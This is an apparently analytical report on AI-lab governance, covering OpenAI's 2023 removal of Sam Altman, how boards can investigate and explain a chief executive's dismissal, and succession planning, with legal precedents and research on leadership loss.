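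The agreements still fall well short of the pledge. *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (Mother Jones, 2026) reported that they are temporary, and that OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo may interview and can withhold information for technical, security or intellectual property reasons. The assessors have no access to Slack, where staff discuss their work. In October METR had proposed access to code and infrastructure comparable to that of an employee studying the same questions, and OpenAI acknowledged that METR's assignment is narrower than what METR proposed. Mikita Balesni, one of the dismissed researchers, wrote that he had asked colleagues why they were still negotiating over access that Altman had already promised, and that "nobody had a good answer."

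Time may limit the assessors as much as access does. METR's team had only six days on site for its earlier investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and it relied heavily on AI agents to read the records. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the investigators, said the agents' analyses often missed key details or were wrong. With four months, the assessors should be able to read more of the records themselves.

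It is unclear what the board will receive. OpenAI described the assessments as a way to inform the public and help its researchers, and said they support its commitments under the White House accord. Under that accord, the SSC or another board committee should receive the findings. To be useful, the reports should reach directors unredacted and at the same time as they reach management. They should also list everything OpenAI refused to provide, because directors have the power to demand it.

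According to Mowshowitz, none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. The issue with GPT-4 Turbo was a failure to follow them. An assessor studying the model might have found it safe without discovering that it had not been through the review. If the SSC had a budget, it could commission a check of OpenAI's compliance itself and choose an assessor whose next contract did not depend on OpenAI's managers.

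## Investigating a chief executive before removal

By the autumn of 2023, OpenAI's outside directors suspected that Altman had repeatedly misled them, but they had no agreed procedure for finding out whether they were right. They relied on their own dealings with him, conversations with senior executives, and a memo that Sutskever had compiled in secret. They did not ask Altman for his side before dismissing him.

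### How four directors reached their decision

Toner testified that the process started when Sutskever raised concerns about Altman, as Ortutay and O'Brien reported in *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* (2026). Sutskever had considered Altman's removal for at least a year. In an October 2025 deposition, excerpted on LessWrong as *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, he said it had not been feasible while most of the directors were friendly with Altman. It became feasible after directors left in 2023.

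Toner said in May 2024 that the decisive conversations took place in October 2023, when two executives, evidently Sutskever and Murati, told directors that they could not trust Altman and that giving him feedback was pointless. According to *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster* (Field, 2026), the four directors signed the document dismissing him on 16 November. They therefore deliberated for less than seven weeks.

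During that time, either D'Angelo or the three outside directors together asked Sutskever for screenshots to support what he had told them. He wrote a 52-page memo accusing Altman of lying, undermining his executives and setting them against one another. He also wrote a memo criticising Brockman. In *OpenAI #16*, thezvi puts the material on both men at seventy pages. Sutskever sent the memos as disappearing messages because he feared a leak. He kept the main one from Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to make the directors' discussions "disappear".

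Most or all of the screenshots came from Murati, and Sutskever did not check her claims with anyone else. He wrote, for example, that the start-up investor Y Combinator had pushed Altman out for similar behaviour. Murati had told him this after hearing it from Brad Lightcap, OpenAI's chief operating officer, but Sutskever never asked Lightcap. He also wrote that Altman had misreported the view of Jason Kwon, formerly OpenAI's general counsel, on whether GPT-4 Turbo needed a safety review. He did not ask Kwon either, and admitted in 2025 that he did not know whether the model had gone through the review.

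That claim may well have been true, and Murati later supported it under oath. But she had first-hand knowledge only of what Altman had told her, and Kwon was the best witness to what the lawyers had advised. Sutskever had suggested in the memo that the directors speak to several other people. He didn't know whether they had, and said it had not occurred to him to interview those people himself. He now regards second-hand knowledge as "an invitation for further investigation".

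The outside directors also had their own evidence. Heath (2026) reported in *'Sideshow' concerns and billionaire dreams* that McCauley agreed in her deposition that six incidents had contributed to the decision to remove Altman. The directors had witnessed three of them firsthand: the delay in adding an AI safety expert to the board, the launch of ChatGPT without notice, and Altman's claim that McCauley wanted Toner to leave. The other three concerned safety reviews of versions of GPT-4, including a test release in India. An investigator could have checked much of this against the joint safety board's records in a few days.

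Toner said the directors told almost nobody in advance except their lawyers. Murati learned of the decision the night before the announcement, and Microsoft learned only minutes before the public did. OpenAI has since referred to "advisors to the prior Board" without naming them.

The witnesses disagree about how well the process worked. The board publicly called it "deliberative", but Sutskever thought it was rushed. *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle* (Robertson, Lopatto and Field, 2026) reports that Murati said the board had not followed a process people could trust. She described her complaints as "completely management related". Toner testified that these complaints were a significant factor in the decision, and that Murati then showed no interest in telling her staff this.

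Both accounts could be accurate, because an executive can complain bitterly about her boss without wanting the board to dismiss him. A formal interview would have let the directors ask Murati whether she would stand by her evidence in public. Altman denies being dishonest.

Sutskever's criticism of the process deserves some caution because he still had a financial interest in OpenAI when he gave his deposition and thought the company was probably paying his lawyers. But he also confirmed the memo's accusations in court, which did not help the company. His role in 2023 is a larger problem because he compiled the evidence, complained in it about Altman's treatment of him, and then cast a vote that the outside directors needed. An ordinary inquiry would have had different people make the complaint, gather the evidence, and vote.

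### What the March 2024 review found and left out

After Altman's return, the new board formed a committee of two, Taylor and Summers. They interviewed several law firms and chose two lawyers from WilmerHale, according to an update OpenAI (2023) published on 8 December. The firm examined more than 30,000 documents and interviewed dozens of people over three months.

OpenAI published a summary of WilmerHale's findings in March 2024. The firm found that the earlier board had acted on "an abridged timeframe", without warning key stakeholders, carrying out a full inquiry or letting Altman address its concerns. The directors had believed that removing him would ease management problems, and had not expected to destabilise the company. (Sutskever had expected employees not to feel strongly either way.) WilmerHale concluded that the board had acted within its broad discretion, but that Altman's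 conduct "did not mandate removal".

Hardly anything obliges a board to dismiss a chief executive, so Altman's conduct could have justified removal without mandating it. The summary doesn't settle whether his conduct justified removal.

WilmerHale also found that the decision arose from a breakdown of trust rather than concerns about product safety. That account leaves out a lot, because three of the six incidents in McCauley's testimony concerned Altman's candour about safety reviews. The directors may not have thought any of these models dangerous, but they had come to doubt what he told them about whether the models had been reviewed.

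OpenAI released no written report, witness list or evidence. The public therefore doesn't know which of the directors' accusations WilmerHale tested or whether it found them true. The New Yorker reported that Altman recalled directors who joined later receiving oral briefings on the details, but a person involved disputed this. According to Robertson and colleagues, Zilis testified that her main concern was that the firm had not told the public what really happened.

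McCauley had doubts about Taylor's independence. Altman had earlier proposed Taylor as a director, and she recalled Taylor himself saying that his long acquaintance and many connections with Altman might be a conflict. Sutskever said he had no reason to doubt either man's independence. Another weakness was that the review began after the company had rehired Altman, so a finding against him would have meant dismissing him a second time.

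### The standard procedure

Companies usually investigate a chief executive in roughly the following order, although an urgent case may require some steps at the same time.

| Step | What it involves | Status under Delaware law |
|---|---|---|
| Special committee | Directors with no personal stake in the outcome run the inquiry | Optional; one director is enough |
| Separate lawyers | The committee hires a firm that does not work for management | Good practice |
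| Preserving records | The committee secures emails, messages and devices before anyone can delete them | Compulsory once a lawsuit is reasonably likely |
| Interviews | Lawyers question first-hand witnesses, explaining that they act for the committee or company and not for the witness | Good practice |
| Administrative leave | The chief executive keeps his pay but temporarily gives up authority and access to systems | Optional, subject to his contract |
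| Hearing | He sees the allegations and answers them, with his own lawyer | Optional when dismissing an officer |
| Reasoned decision | The directors vote on written findings and record their reasons | They must inform themselves, but need not give reasons |

Delaware law lets a board dismiss a chief executive without cause and, under *Klaassen v. Allegro*, without warning him first. His contract may still entitle him to compensation.

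The duty of care is the main legal constraint on the directors. In *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), the Delaware Supreme Court held directors liable for approving the sale of their company after a two-hour meeting, without studying the terms. But most companies' charters now protect directors from paying damages for carelessness.

A director has a stronger claim to a hearing than an officer does. In *Campbell v. Loew's* (1957), Delaware's Court of Chancery held that stockholders who want to remove a director for cause must first tell him the charges and let him respond. A company that adopts a "for cause" rule to protect its outside directors should therefore expect to hold hearings. Altman was a director as well as an officer, but OpenAI's bylaws let a majority remove him without cause.

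A careful inquiry also protects the company. In 2019 McDonald's dismissed its chief executive, Steve Easterbrook, over a relationship with an employee, and let him keep a large severance package. After a tip the following year, investigators found evidence of further relationships in the company's own email system. He eventually repaid about $105 million. An inquiry can be quick. Kroger's directors learned of a concern about their chief executive's personal conduct on 21 February 2025, had outside lawyers investigate under a special committee, and announced his resignation on 3 March. A long pattern of misleading statements would take longer to establish than a single episode.

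### Whether the directors needed to keep it secret

Toner's defence is that Altman would have done everything he could to undermine the board if he had suspected what it was considering. There is good evidence for this. In April 2023 he emailed the directors that D'Angelo's conflict of interest had grown too large for him to stay on the board. Toner testified that D'Angelo's company did not meet the board's agreed standard for a disqualifying conflict, because it did not train its own advanced models. When she objected, Brockman offered a different reason for removing him. She concluded that he and Altman were looking for an excuse to remove a director who had become more active. Six months later Altman was discussing Toner's departure, an idea that Sutskever admits he supported at one point.

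The vote was also fragile, because Altman needed to win over only one of the four directors. According to the New Yorker reporting that thezvi quotes, after his dismissal he set up what he called a "sort of government-in-exile", and his phone records show more than twelve hours of calls a day.

Secrecy only delayed Altman's campaign and left the directors badly prepared to answer it. They had little independently checked evidence to show employees, whose letter objected to "the process through which you terminated Sam Altman". Better evidence might not have persuaded employees with a large share sale at stake, but it would have removed their most reasonable complaint.

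Asking questions openly had worked at least once. After hearing concerns about the OpenAI Startup Fund at a dinner, D'Angelo emailed the board about it, and the directors learned from the replies that Altman owned the fund.

The defence justifies keeping Altman uninformed until the directors had four signatures and copies of the important records, but it does not explain why they refused him a hearing afterwards. On 17 November they could have removed him and Brockman from the board, put Altman on paid leave and given him a week to answer written allegations. Even if Sutskever had then changed his mind, the three outside directors could have outvoted him three to one.

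### Leave, a standing investigator and triggers

OpenAI did not mention a procedure for investigating a chief executive when it announced its governance changes along with the review's findings. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic appears to have published one. The board could adopt several measures short of dismissal.

Paid leave is easier to reverse than dismissal and prevents a chief executive from directing witnesses or controlling records, but it also gives the executive time to fight back. In June 2014 the clothing company American Apparel suspended its founder, Dov Charney, pending his dismissal. Within weeks he had worked with an investment firm to increase his stake from 27% to about 43%, and most of the directors had been replaced. But the new directors continued the investigation and dismissed him that December. Charney lost because the investment firm controlled how his shares voted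 and did not insist on his return, whereas OpenAI's directors had no such backer.

The outside directors could retain a law firm or a retired judge as a standing investigator, so that the board would not have to spend time choosing one when a concern arose. The investigator would have a fixed budget and direct access to company records. Each year, the investigator could also check a sample of management's statements to the board, so that asking for documents would not signal a crisis. An investigator who wants to keep the job may avoid offending either the directors or the chief executive. A single fixed term would reduce this risk, as would barring the investigator's firm from other work for the company.

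Before any accusation arises, the board and chief executive could agree on triggers that automatically start an inquiry, such as written evidence that an officer misled the board about a safety review, or a request from any two outside directors. With such triggers, OpenAI's board could have had several short reports on particular incidents by November 2023, and would not have needed to judge a whole pattern at once. However, executives with a grievance could use the triggers against a rival, so the investigator would need to be able to close weak cases quickly.

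### A timetable for the autumn of 2023

The hypothetical timetable below combines all three measures. It assumes that the bylaws had already created a committee of the three outside directors with the power to suspend or dismiss the chief executive.

| Date in 2023 | Step | Where it could leak or stall |
|---|---|---|
| Monday 16 October | Two executives submit evidence that Altman misled the board about safety reviews; the investigator starts work | Directors argue over whether the evidence meets the trigger |
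| 17–27 October | The investigator copies records and interviews the complainants and Kwon | A witness or the technical staff warn Altman |
| Monday 30 October | The investigator reports, and the committee decides whether to continue | If it stops, Altman may find out who complained |
| Tuesday 7 November | The committee tells Altman the allegations and puts him on paid leave for 30 days | Staff and investors find out, and some threaten to leave |
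| 8–21 November | The investigator completes the interviews | Altman's allies refuse to cooperate |
| Wednesday 22 November | Altman receives the draft findings | He asks for more time, or someone leaks them |
| Wednesday 29 November | The committee hears his response | New evidence requires more interviews |
| Monday 4 December | The committee decides and records its reasons | One member is absent and the other two disagree |
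| Thursday 7 December | The leave expires | The committee has still not decided |

Without a committee already in place, the full board would have had to vote on the suspension, and the outside directors would again have needed the vote of Sutskever, one of the main witnesses. A committee of three could act with two votes. The bylaws would also have to prevent the board from dissolving the committee or removing its members during an inquiry.

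Keeping the committee's legal advice from Altman would be harder. *Kalisman v. Friedman* includes an exception for openly formed committees, and a permanent committee that everyone knew about would fit it better than four directors meeting secretly. Altman could still argue that the exception did not cover an inquiry he knew nothing about, so the committee's lawyers would probably want the secret stage to be as short as possible.

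The date of the suspension is also awkward because it falls on the eve of OpenAI's developer conference on 6 November, where Altman announced GPT-4 Turbo. Waiting until 7 November would have avoided this, but would have let him launch a model while the investigator was still examining whether he had been truthful about its safety review. The committee could have postponed the launch without suspending him, but that would have revealed that something was wrong.

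Thirty days is short compared with the three months that WilmerHale took. It might be enough if the investigator tested only a few specific claims, such as McCauley's six incidents, and left the wider question of trust to the directors. The rules must also specify what happens if the leave expires before a decision. Automatically reinstating or dismissing the chief executive at that point would let one side benefit from delay. A better rule would allow one two-week extension, if the investigator certifies that it is necessary, and then require the committee to vote on the evidence it has.

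## Explaining a removal to staff, investors and the public

A board that has tested its evidence still has to tell other people what it found. OpenAI's directors gave a two-sentence reason for removing Altman on 17 November 2023 and added very little before he returned five days later.

### What the board told people, and when

When the directors told Altman around noon on Friday that they were removing him, he asked how he could help. They asked him to support the interim chief executive, and he promised he would, but changed his mind within hours, according to the Star-Advertiser's *Inside OpenAI’s crisis over the future of artificial intelligence*. The board does not seem to have had a plan in case he withdrew his support.

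Satya Nadella of Microsoft learned of Altman's dismissal when someone pulled him out of a meeting, Parameter reported from his testimony. OpenAI announced it publicly minutes later, in a statement that gave far more space to Murati than to the reason for the dismissal. The board called her "exceptionally qualified", expected a "seamless transition" and thanked Altman for his contributions. It did not name anyone who would answer questions or say when it would give further news.

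Brockman said he got a text from Sutskever at 12:19 and learned on a call a few minutes later that he was no longer chair. He published this account the same evening (O'Brien, 2023), so the first detailed public description of the removal came from one of the two men who had lost their board seats.

Sutskever spoke for the board at an all-staff meeting. Platformer's *OpenAI's alignment problem* dates the meeting to Saturday, while other reports date it to Friday afternoon. He suggested that the removal had been necessary to make sure OpenAI built AGI that benefits humanity. The Information reported that when someone asked whether this was a coup, he said he understood the choice of word but disagreed with it. The written announcement had cited a lack of candour, so employees could fairly wonder whether the directors also thought Altman was endangering the mission, and how.

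OpenAI's executives pressed the directors for examples to justify removing Altman. At one point they threatened to quit unless the board explained itself or resigned within 30 minutes, according to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of reporting by Keach Hagey of the Wall Street Journal. The directors did neither. They had a 52-page memo of alleged examples, but the Journal reported in 2023 that they told executives Altman was so deft that they could not give a specific one.

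According to Sutskever's deposition, the executives warned the board that OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman did not return, and that this would be inconsistent with its mission. Toner replied that it would be consistent. Her reading of a charity's duties was defensible, but the executives had asked what Altman had done, and her reply told them only that the directors were prepared to lose the company.

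On Saturday, after several conversations with the board, chief operating officer Brad Lightcap told staff in a memo that the decision was not a response to malfeasance or to anything in the company's financial, business, safety or security practices. He called it a breakdown in communication. The directors did not publicly correct him, although several of their complaints concerned safety reviews.

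In a second statement on Sunday, the board stood by its decision and blamed Altman's "behavior and lack of transparency in his interactions with the board", again without giving an example. According to Field, Murati texted Nadella that she was "not putting [her] name on this". At around 2:30 on Monday morning, she told Altman that the directors had "walked me through all the reasons". The directors could evidently explain their decision in private, but by then they were replacing her as interim chief executive.

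Nadella testified that the board "never gave me a specific answer" about why it removed Altman, and he guessed that jealousy might have played a part, according to the Financial Times' *Satya Nadella says the attempt to remove Sam Altman from OpenAI*. On the Monday after the firing, he had said, "Surprises are bad," as Jones (2023) reported in *After being blindsided by Sam Altman firing, Satya Nadella vows OpenAI governance*.

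### Why the directors said so little

According to press accounts of the meetings, the directors told executives they could not go into detail for legal reasons. Sutskever has since criticised the legal advice the board accepted (*Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman's OpenAI Ouster*). Governance experts consulted by Atkins thought poor governance was a more likely cause of the crisis than poor lawyers (*OpenAI Ouster About Governance, Not Bad Counsel, Pros Say*, 2026). Both views could be right, since lawyers usually advise clients to say little and a board has to decide how much weight to give that advice.

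The directors also wanted to protect Murati, who had supplied much of the evidence. In *OpenAI #12*, thezvi draws this explanation from Hagey's reporting but notes that it does not account for why the directors did not give Murati herself their reasons when they asked her to take over. Khaleej Times reported that she pressed them for a fuller justification. Toner testified that Murati wanted the board to "legitimize" the decision and did not realize that her own support would do that.

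Robertson and colleagues report that Toner described a "pattern of behavior" rather than a single act. A pattern is harder to explain in a press release, because each incident looks minor alone and the accused can offer an innocent explanation for it.

Others explained the removal in the board's place. According to *Sam Altman and the Question of Trust at OpenAI*, a summary of New Yorker reporting, Altman's adviser Chris Lehane, a crisis-communications manager, presented it as a coup by rogue effective altruists and urged an aggressive social-media campaign. Reid Hoffman, the former director, looked for embezzlement or harassment and found neither. Fortune (2023) reported that the board's reasons were still unclear by Sunday.

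thezvi calls the coup story false and blames Altman's allies for spreading it. He sympathises with the directors' decision, but the testimony since then mostly supports him about their motives. Still, the directors made the story easier to believe. Sutskever had told staff that the mission required the removal, and Toner had told executives that the mission might survive the company.

### What the law restricts

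Defamation is the most obvious legal risk. American law lets people sue over a false statement of fact that harms their reputation, so truth is a complete defence. Altman was clearly a public figure, so under *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964) and later cases he would also have had to prove that the speaker knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. California law further protects statements made without malice to people who share an interest in the matter, a group that probably includes employees and might include a large investor. The directors could therefore have told staff and Microsoft more than they told the public, at fairly low risk.

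The board would have been reckless to publish the unchecked claim that Y Combinator had pushed Altman out. It could much more safely have said that it had not known in advance about the launch of ChatGPT, since the directors knew this firsthand. The vague phrase "not consistently candid" did not protect Altman or the board very well, because it already came close to calling him a liar. Toner accused him much more bluntly in May 2024, and he is not known to have sued her.

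Employment terms can also limit what a board says. Severance agreements often bar both sides from criticising each other, and an executive's payout may depend on whether the company dismissed him for cause. Altman's terms are not public, but he had a small salary and no direct equity, so severance was probably a minor concern. A board can settle these clauses most easily when it hires a chief executive.

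Attorney-client privilege keeps a client's conversations with its lawyers out of court. In *Upjohn v. United States* (1981), the Supreme Court held that the privilege covers those conversations but not the underlying facts, so directors can describe what they saw without losing the privilege over their lawyers' advice. Publishing the lawyers' conclusions is riskier. After Baylor University released a summary of its lawyers' findings on sexual assault, a federal court ruled in 2017 that the university had waived the privilege over what it had told those lawyers. A board that wants to publish findings should ask for a separate factual report from the start.

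The people who complained have the strongest case for confidentiality, because they may still work for the person they accused. But the board's complaints about ChatGPT, the Startup Fund and Altman's attempt to remove Toner did not depend on information from Murati.

If the board had made these claims publicly, Altman would have had to answer them instead of asking what he was supposed to have done, and reporters could have checked some of them. None of the claims would have ended the argument, because the complaint about ChatGPT might have looked petty, Altman had an explanation for the fund, and the account of what he had said about Toner relied on the word of two directors.

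### What a first-day statement needs

The table compares the announcement of 17 November with what the board could have included.

| Subject | In the announcement | What the board could have added |
|---|---|---|
| The decision | The names of the four remaining directors | That all four had signed it |
| The reason | A lack of candour | Two or three incidents the directors knew about first-hand |
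| What was not alleged | Nothing | Whether the board suspected theft, harassment or false accounts |
| The evidence | A "deliberative review process" | How long it lasted, and which claims still needed testing |
| Altman's reply | Nothing | How and when he could respond |
| The interim leader | Praise for Murati | A statement of support from Murati, agreed beforehand |
| Employees' interests | Nothing | What the board knew about the future of the pending share sale |
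| Next steps | A search for a permanent chief executive | A contact, a time for the next update and a date for findings |

The row on what was not alleged needs care. Ruling out financial misconduct would have calmed investors, but the directors could honestly do so only if someone had checked for it. Lightcap's memo ruled out too much, which shows the danger of leaving this statement to management.

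Murati's support mattered more than any wording of the announcement. The directors could have asked her before the vote whether she would defend the decision in front of her staff. If she had refused, they would have known they needed another interim leader or more time.

### Preparing before a crisis

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic appears to have published a plan for explaining a chief executive's removal. Most of the preparation takes little effort and can start before anyone is under suspicion.

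The board should name one director to speak for it, and a deputy. OpenAI's staff heard from Sutskever, who was also a complainant and their colleague, and its executives heard from several directors at once. An outside chair is the natural choice, though a good chair may handle hostile questioning poorly.

The company's communications staff answer to the chief executive, so the board needs its own communications adviser. The board could keep a firm on a small retainer and tell it about a removal only a day or two beforehand. Each additional person told increases the risk of a leak, but an adviser would at least have asked the directors on 16 November what they planned to say when executives asked for examples.

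Separate drafts for staff, investors, business partners and regulators should be consistent on the facts, but each should address its readers' concerns. Employees want to know about their pay, their manager and their shares. A partner like Microsoft wants to know whether its contracts and services are safe, and the attorneys general want to know who now controls the charity. A listed company generally cannot tell favoured investors first unless they agree to keep the news confidential. It must report a chief executive's departure to the securities regulator within four business days, though the report need not give the reasons.

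The board can give people a reason to wait by saying when it will next update them, perhaps that evening and then every morning. It must keep to that schedule even when it has nothing new to report. Promising to publish findings by a certain date is a bigger commitment because the findings may embarrass the directors, and people might believe the directors for the same reason.

### When a board gave its reasons

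On 1 May 2025 the American retailer Kohl's announced that it had dismissed its chief executive, Ashley Buchanan, for cause. Outside lawyers reporting to the audit committee had found that he directed business to a vendor founded by someone he had a personal relationship with, on terms unusually good for the vendor. He had also caused Kohl's to sign a multimillion-dollar consulting agreement involving the same person, and had not disclosed the relationship. The company said the dismissal was unrelated to its results and that no other employee was involved. Its chair, Michael Bender, became interim chief executive.

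Kohl's shares rose that day, and no campaign for Buchanan's return followed. The company had described particular transactions, the rule he broke and who had investigated, without naming the other person involved. But it also released preliminary sales figures that day, which makes the share price hard to interpret. Buchanan had also been in the job for only about a hundred days, whereas OpenAI's directors were dismissing a co-founder whom most of the staff admired.

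### What studies of explanations find

Few studies examine how a board's stated reasons for a dismissal affect the reaction to it, partly because boards so often obscure those reasons. *What's All That (Strategic) Noise?* (Graffin, Carpenter and Boivie, 2011) found that companies tended to release other significant news around the announcement of a new chief executive, which makes it harder to tell what investors think of the change. *Shareholder Wealth Effects of CEO Departures* (Dedman and Lin, 2002) found that British companies' share prices fell on news of a departure, particularly a dismissal or a move to another job, but it did not compare good explanations with bad ones.

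Research on employees is more helpful. *To Justify or Excuse?* (2003), by John Shaw, Eric Wild and Jason Colquitt, pooled 54 samples of people affected by decisions at work and elsewhere. Those who received an adequate explanation judged the decision fairer and were less inclined to retaliate or withdraw, especially when the outcome was bad for them. Excuses, where decision-makers claim they had no real choice, worked better than justifications, where they accept responsibility and defend the choice. A board that removes a popular chief executive can honestly offer only a justification.

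Early disclosure also seems to help. In an experiment reported in *Stealing Thunder* (2005), Laura Arpan and David Roskos-Ewoldsen had people read about a company in a crisis. Participants found the company more credible when it disclosed the problem before anyone else did. Reading about an unfamiliar company is very different from losing one's own boss, so the result supports early disclosure but doesn't show how much it would have helped OpenAI.

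### What an explanation cannot change

Murati and Sutskever knew the case against Altman better than almost anyone, yet both signed the staff letter demanding that the board resign. Murati feared that the company would fall apart, and Sutskever did not want it destroyed. A fuller statement from the board might have persuaded some of the other employees who signed, but it would not have replaced the money they expected from the share sale or guaranteed that OpenAI could survive without Altman.

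Good communication also cannot make up for weak evidence. If the directors had published Sutskever's memo on the first day, Altman's allies could have used its unchecked claims to discredit the rest. Altman is still chief executive even though much of the directors' account is now public, some of it given under oath.

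## Succession planning and dependence on founders

OpenAI's directors spent several weeks deciding whether to remove Altman, but they told their chosen replacement only the night before they removed him. When she turned against them, they had to look for someone else over a weekend, while staff and investors demanded that they resign.

### The search for a successor in 2023

When the directors dismissed Altman, they named Mira Murati interim chief executive in the same document. She seemed a reasonable choice because she was the chief technology officer, the staff knew her, and she had complained to the directors about Altman. But according to Khaleej Times, Murati testified that she had wanted him to stay in the job.

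The two sides blame each other for what followed. According to Field, Toner testified that Murati was "remarkably passive" after the removal. Toner said Murati was waiting to see which way the wind would blow and "didn't realize that she was the wind". Murati said the directors' handling of the removal "caused complete and utter chaos" (Financial Express' *‘My concern with Sam was…’*). She also said rivals, including Google's DeepMind and Musk's companies, tried to recruit OpenAI's staff during the crisis.

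By Sunday evening Murati was working for Altman's return. Drawing on the trial exhibits, Field describes 78 text messages that she and Altman exchanged over the next 14 hours. She told him how her meeting with the board was going and who would replace her. He asked whether D'Angelo knew that she had rehired him, and she said yes. Early on Monday she told Microsoft's chief technology officer that they were "close to having the board resign". The directors had given her the authority of a chief executive, apparently without agreeing on its limits. They could have reserved any decision about rehiring Altman for themselves. That would not have won her support, but it would have made her position clear before she accepted.

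That weekend the directors also discussed a merger with Anthropic. The only detailed sworn account is Sutskever's. He testified that Toner told the other directors about a proposal for Anthropic to merge with OpenAI and take over its leadership, but he did not know which side had approached the other first. He then joined a call with Dario and Daniela Amodei and at least one other person from Anthropic, on what he thought was Saturday 18 November. He recalled that the Anthropic participants were excited but raised practical obstacles, and that the talks ended very quickly. Sutskever was "very unhappy" about the idea, but he remembered the other directors as much more supportive, Toner most of all.

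Palazzolo, in *Anthropic Goes It Alone*, reported at the time that OpenAI's board had made the approach, hoping to persuade Dario Amodei to replace Altman. Observer's *11 Executives Driving Anthropic’s Meteoric Rise in the A.I. Boom* (2025) likewise says that Amodei rejected a merger. Sutskever was on the call, so his evidence is good on what people discussed but weaker on who made the approach.

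Amodei had led research at OpenAI and shared the directors' concern about safety, so he was a serious candidate. But merging two competitors would have taken months of work with investors, lawyers and probably regulators, and the board needed a chief executive by Monday. Offering the company to Anthropic was also bound to make people doubt Toner's motives, because a paper that Sutskever remembered as praising Anthropic had caused her dispute with Altman a month earlier.

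The former GitHub chief Nat Friedman and Scale AI's Alexandr Wang reportedly turned the job down too. Emmett Shear said he got the call on Sunday and accepted after considering it for a few hours. He had run a large technology company, but most of OpenAI's staff did not know him, and Murati described him to Altman as "rando twitch guy". Dozens of employees announced their resignations in response to his appointment. He promised that an independent investigator would produce a report within 30 days, but he served for only about three days.

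The directors had good reason not to search widely in October, because any candidate they approached might have warned Altman. A board can avoid this problem only by preparing candidates before it has any complaint about the chief executive.

### Where key-person risk comes from

Key-person risk is the harm a company would suffer from losing one individual, and the bargaining power that individual has as a result. It has at least five sources, and a board has much more influence over some than others.

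| Source | OpenAI in November 2023 | What a board can do beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Altman knew the partners and the plans; others led the research | A lot: make sure at least two executives know every important matter |
| Investor confidence | Altman led the fundraising | Something: have the chair and finance chief meet investors regularly |
| Staff loyalty | Nearly all the staff threatened to follow him | A little: build trust in other leaders, and separate staff pay from his position |
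| Contracts tied to a person | Altman legally owned the OpenAI Startup Fund | Nearly everything: approve or refuse such terms |
| Voting power | One board vote of six, and no controlling shares | A great deal before issuing special shares, very little afterwards |

Contracts are the easiest source of dependence on founders to overlook. Lenders and investors sometimes ask for a key-person clause, which lets them stop funding or renegotiate if a named executive leaves. Such a clause can make a dismissal expensive, even if the board that signed it never considered dismissing anyone. OpenAI had a related problem in 2023, because dismissing Altman as chief executive would not by itself have ended his ownership of a fund that carried OpenAI's name.

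Voting power should be decided first. The Legal 500 advises founders to secure control before their company goes public, noting that Cloudflare's founders ended up in court after trying to add it seven years later. Directors who want to limit a founder's control should start equally early. Altman testified that he resisted Musk's demand for initial control of a for-profit OpenAI for a similar reason. He said leaders of successful companies rarely give up power, so he doubted Musk's promise to reduce his control over time (Gold and Delouya).

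A lab also depends on the knowledge of people other than its chief executive, and on the loyalty staff feel toward them. Three senior researchers resigned the day the board fired Altman, and a lab might find researchers like them harder to replace than an executive who raises money and negotiates with partners. A succession plan that covers only the chief executive would not prepare for such departures.

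### What happens when companies lose a leader

Companies often change leaders when they are already in trouble, so simple comparisons are misleading. Three studies avoid this problem by using events or legal changes that were largely outside the companies' control.

*Do CEOs Matter?* (2020), by Morten Bennedsen, Francisco Pérez-González and Daniel Wolfenzon, used hospital records for the chief executives of about 13,000 small and medium-sized Danish companies. It compared each company's results when its chief executive was in hospital with its results at other times. Stays of ten days or more reduced the operating return on assets, a measure of profitability, by roughly one percentage point. The effect was larger at growing companies and in industries that rely on skilled staff. Hospital stays by other senior executives had no similar effect.

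AI developers are growing quickly and depend heavily on skilled people, so an absence might harm them more than it harmed the average Danish firm. But the study examined temporary absences, when a company can postpone some decisions and nobody has to take sides. It supports having a stand-in ready more than it helps predict what happens after a dismissal.

A founder's death has much larger effects. In *Do Entrepreneurs Matter?* (2013), Sascha Becker and Hans Hvide studied more than 500 deaths among founders of young Norwegian companies, comparing those companies with similar ones whose founders survived. A founder's death reduced sales by about 60% and employment by about 17% on average. Two years after the death, the companies were about 20% less likely to have survived. The effects were stronger when the founder was better educated.

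Most of the Norwegian companies were tiny, and the founder who died was usually the main owner and often did much of the work. OpenAI had about 770 employees in 2023, and Anthropic has several thousand employees and seven founders. Losing one person should therefore shrink their business by a much smaller share. The Norwegian figures are more relevant to a new lab whose investors and researchers joined because of one scientist.

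*Founder Replacement and Startup Performance* (2018), by Michael Ewens and Matt Marx, found that replacing founders can improve the performance of American start-ups funded by venture capital. Start-ups that replaced founders did worse on average, but boards are more likely to replace founders when things are going badly. To separate cause from effect, Ewens and Marx used changes that 14 states made between 1995 and 2016 to the law on non-compete agreements, which restrict people from moving to a rival. These changes made it easier or harder to hire outside executives, without directly reflecting how well any particular start-up was doing. When start-ups replaced founders because outside executives had become easier to hire, their performance improved.

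This study comes closest to examining a board's decision to dismiss a founder, but it has two limitations when applied to an AI developer. It measures success by what investors want, such as a profitable sale or a stock market listing. Its result also depends on a supply of good outside executives, and OpenAI's directors had a few hours to find one. California, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based, does not enforce most non-compete agreements, which makes it easier for a board to recruit a successor from a rival but also for staff to follow a dismissed founder to a rival.

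None of the three studies measures whether a company kept to its mission. A controlling board might accept a substantial loss of revenue to remove a chief executive it could not trust with a dangerous model. The studies suggest the loss will be smaller if a capable replacement is ready.

### Leadership losses at smaller AI labs

Inflection AI was a public benefit corporation, like Anthropic. In March 2024 two of its three founders, Mustafa Suleyman and Karén Simonyan, left for Microsoft with most of its roughly 70 employees. Microsoft reportedly paid Inflection about $650 million, mainly to license its technology. Inflection survived under a new chief executive but turned from its consumer chatbot to selling to businesses. Its directors still had a legal duty to balance its public purpose against profit, but most of the people meant to carry out that purpose had left.

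Safe Superintelligence, which Sutskever co-founded after leaving OpenAI, lost its chief executive, Daniel Gross, to Meta in mid-2025. Sutskever took over the role, and another co-founder, Daniel Levy, became president. The company could fill the post at once because Sutskever, whose reputation had attracted much of its money and talent, was still there, but it has no equally obvious successor if he leaves.

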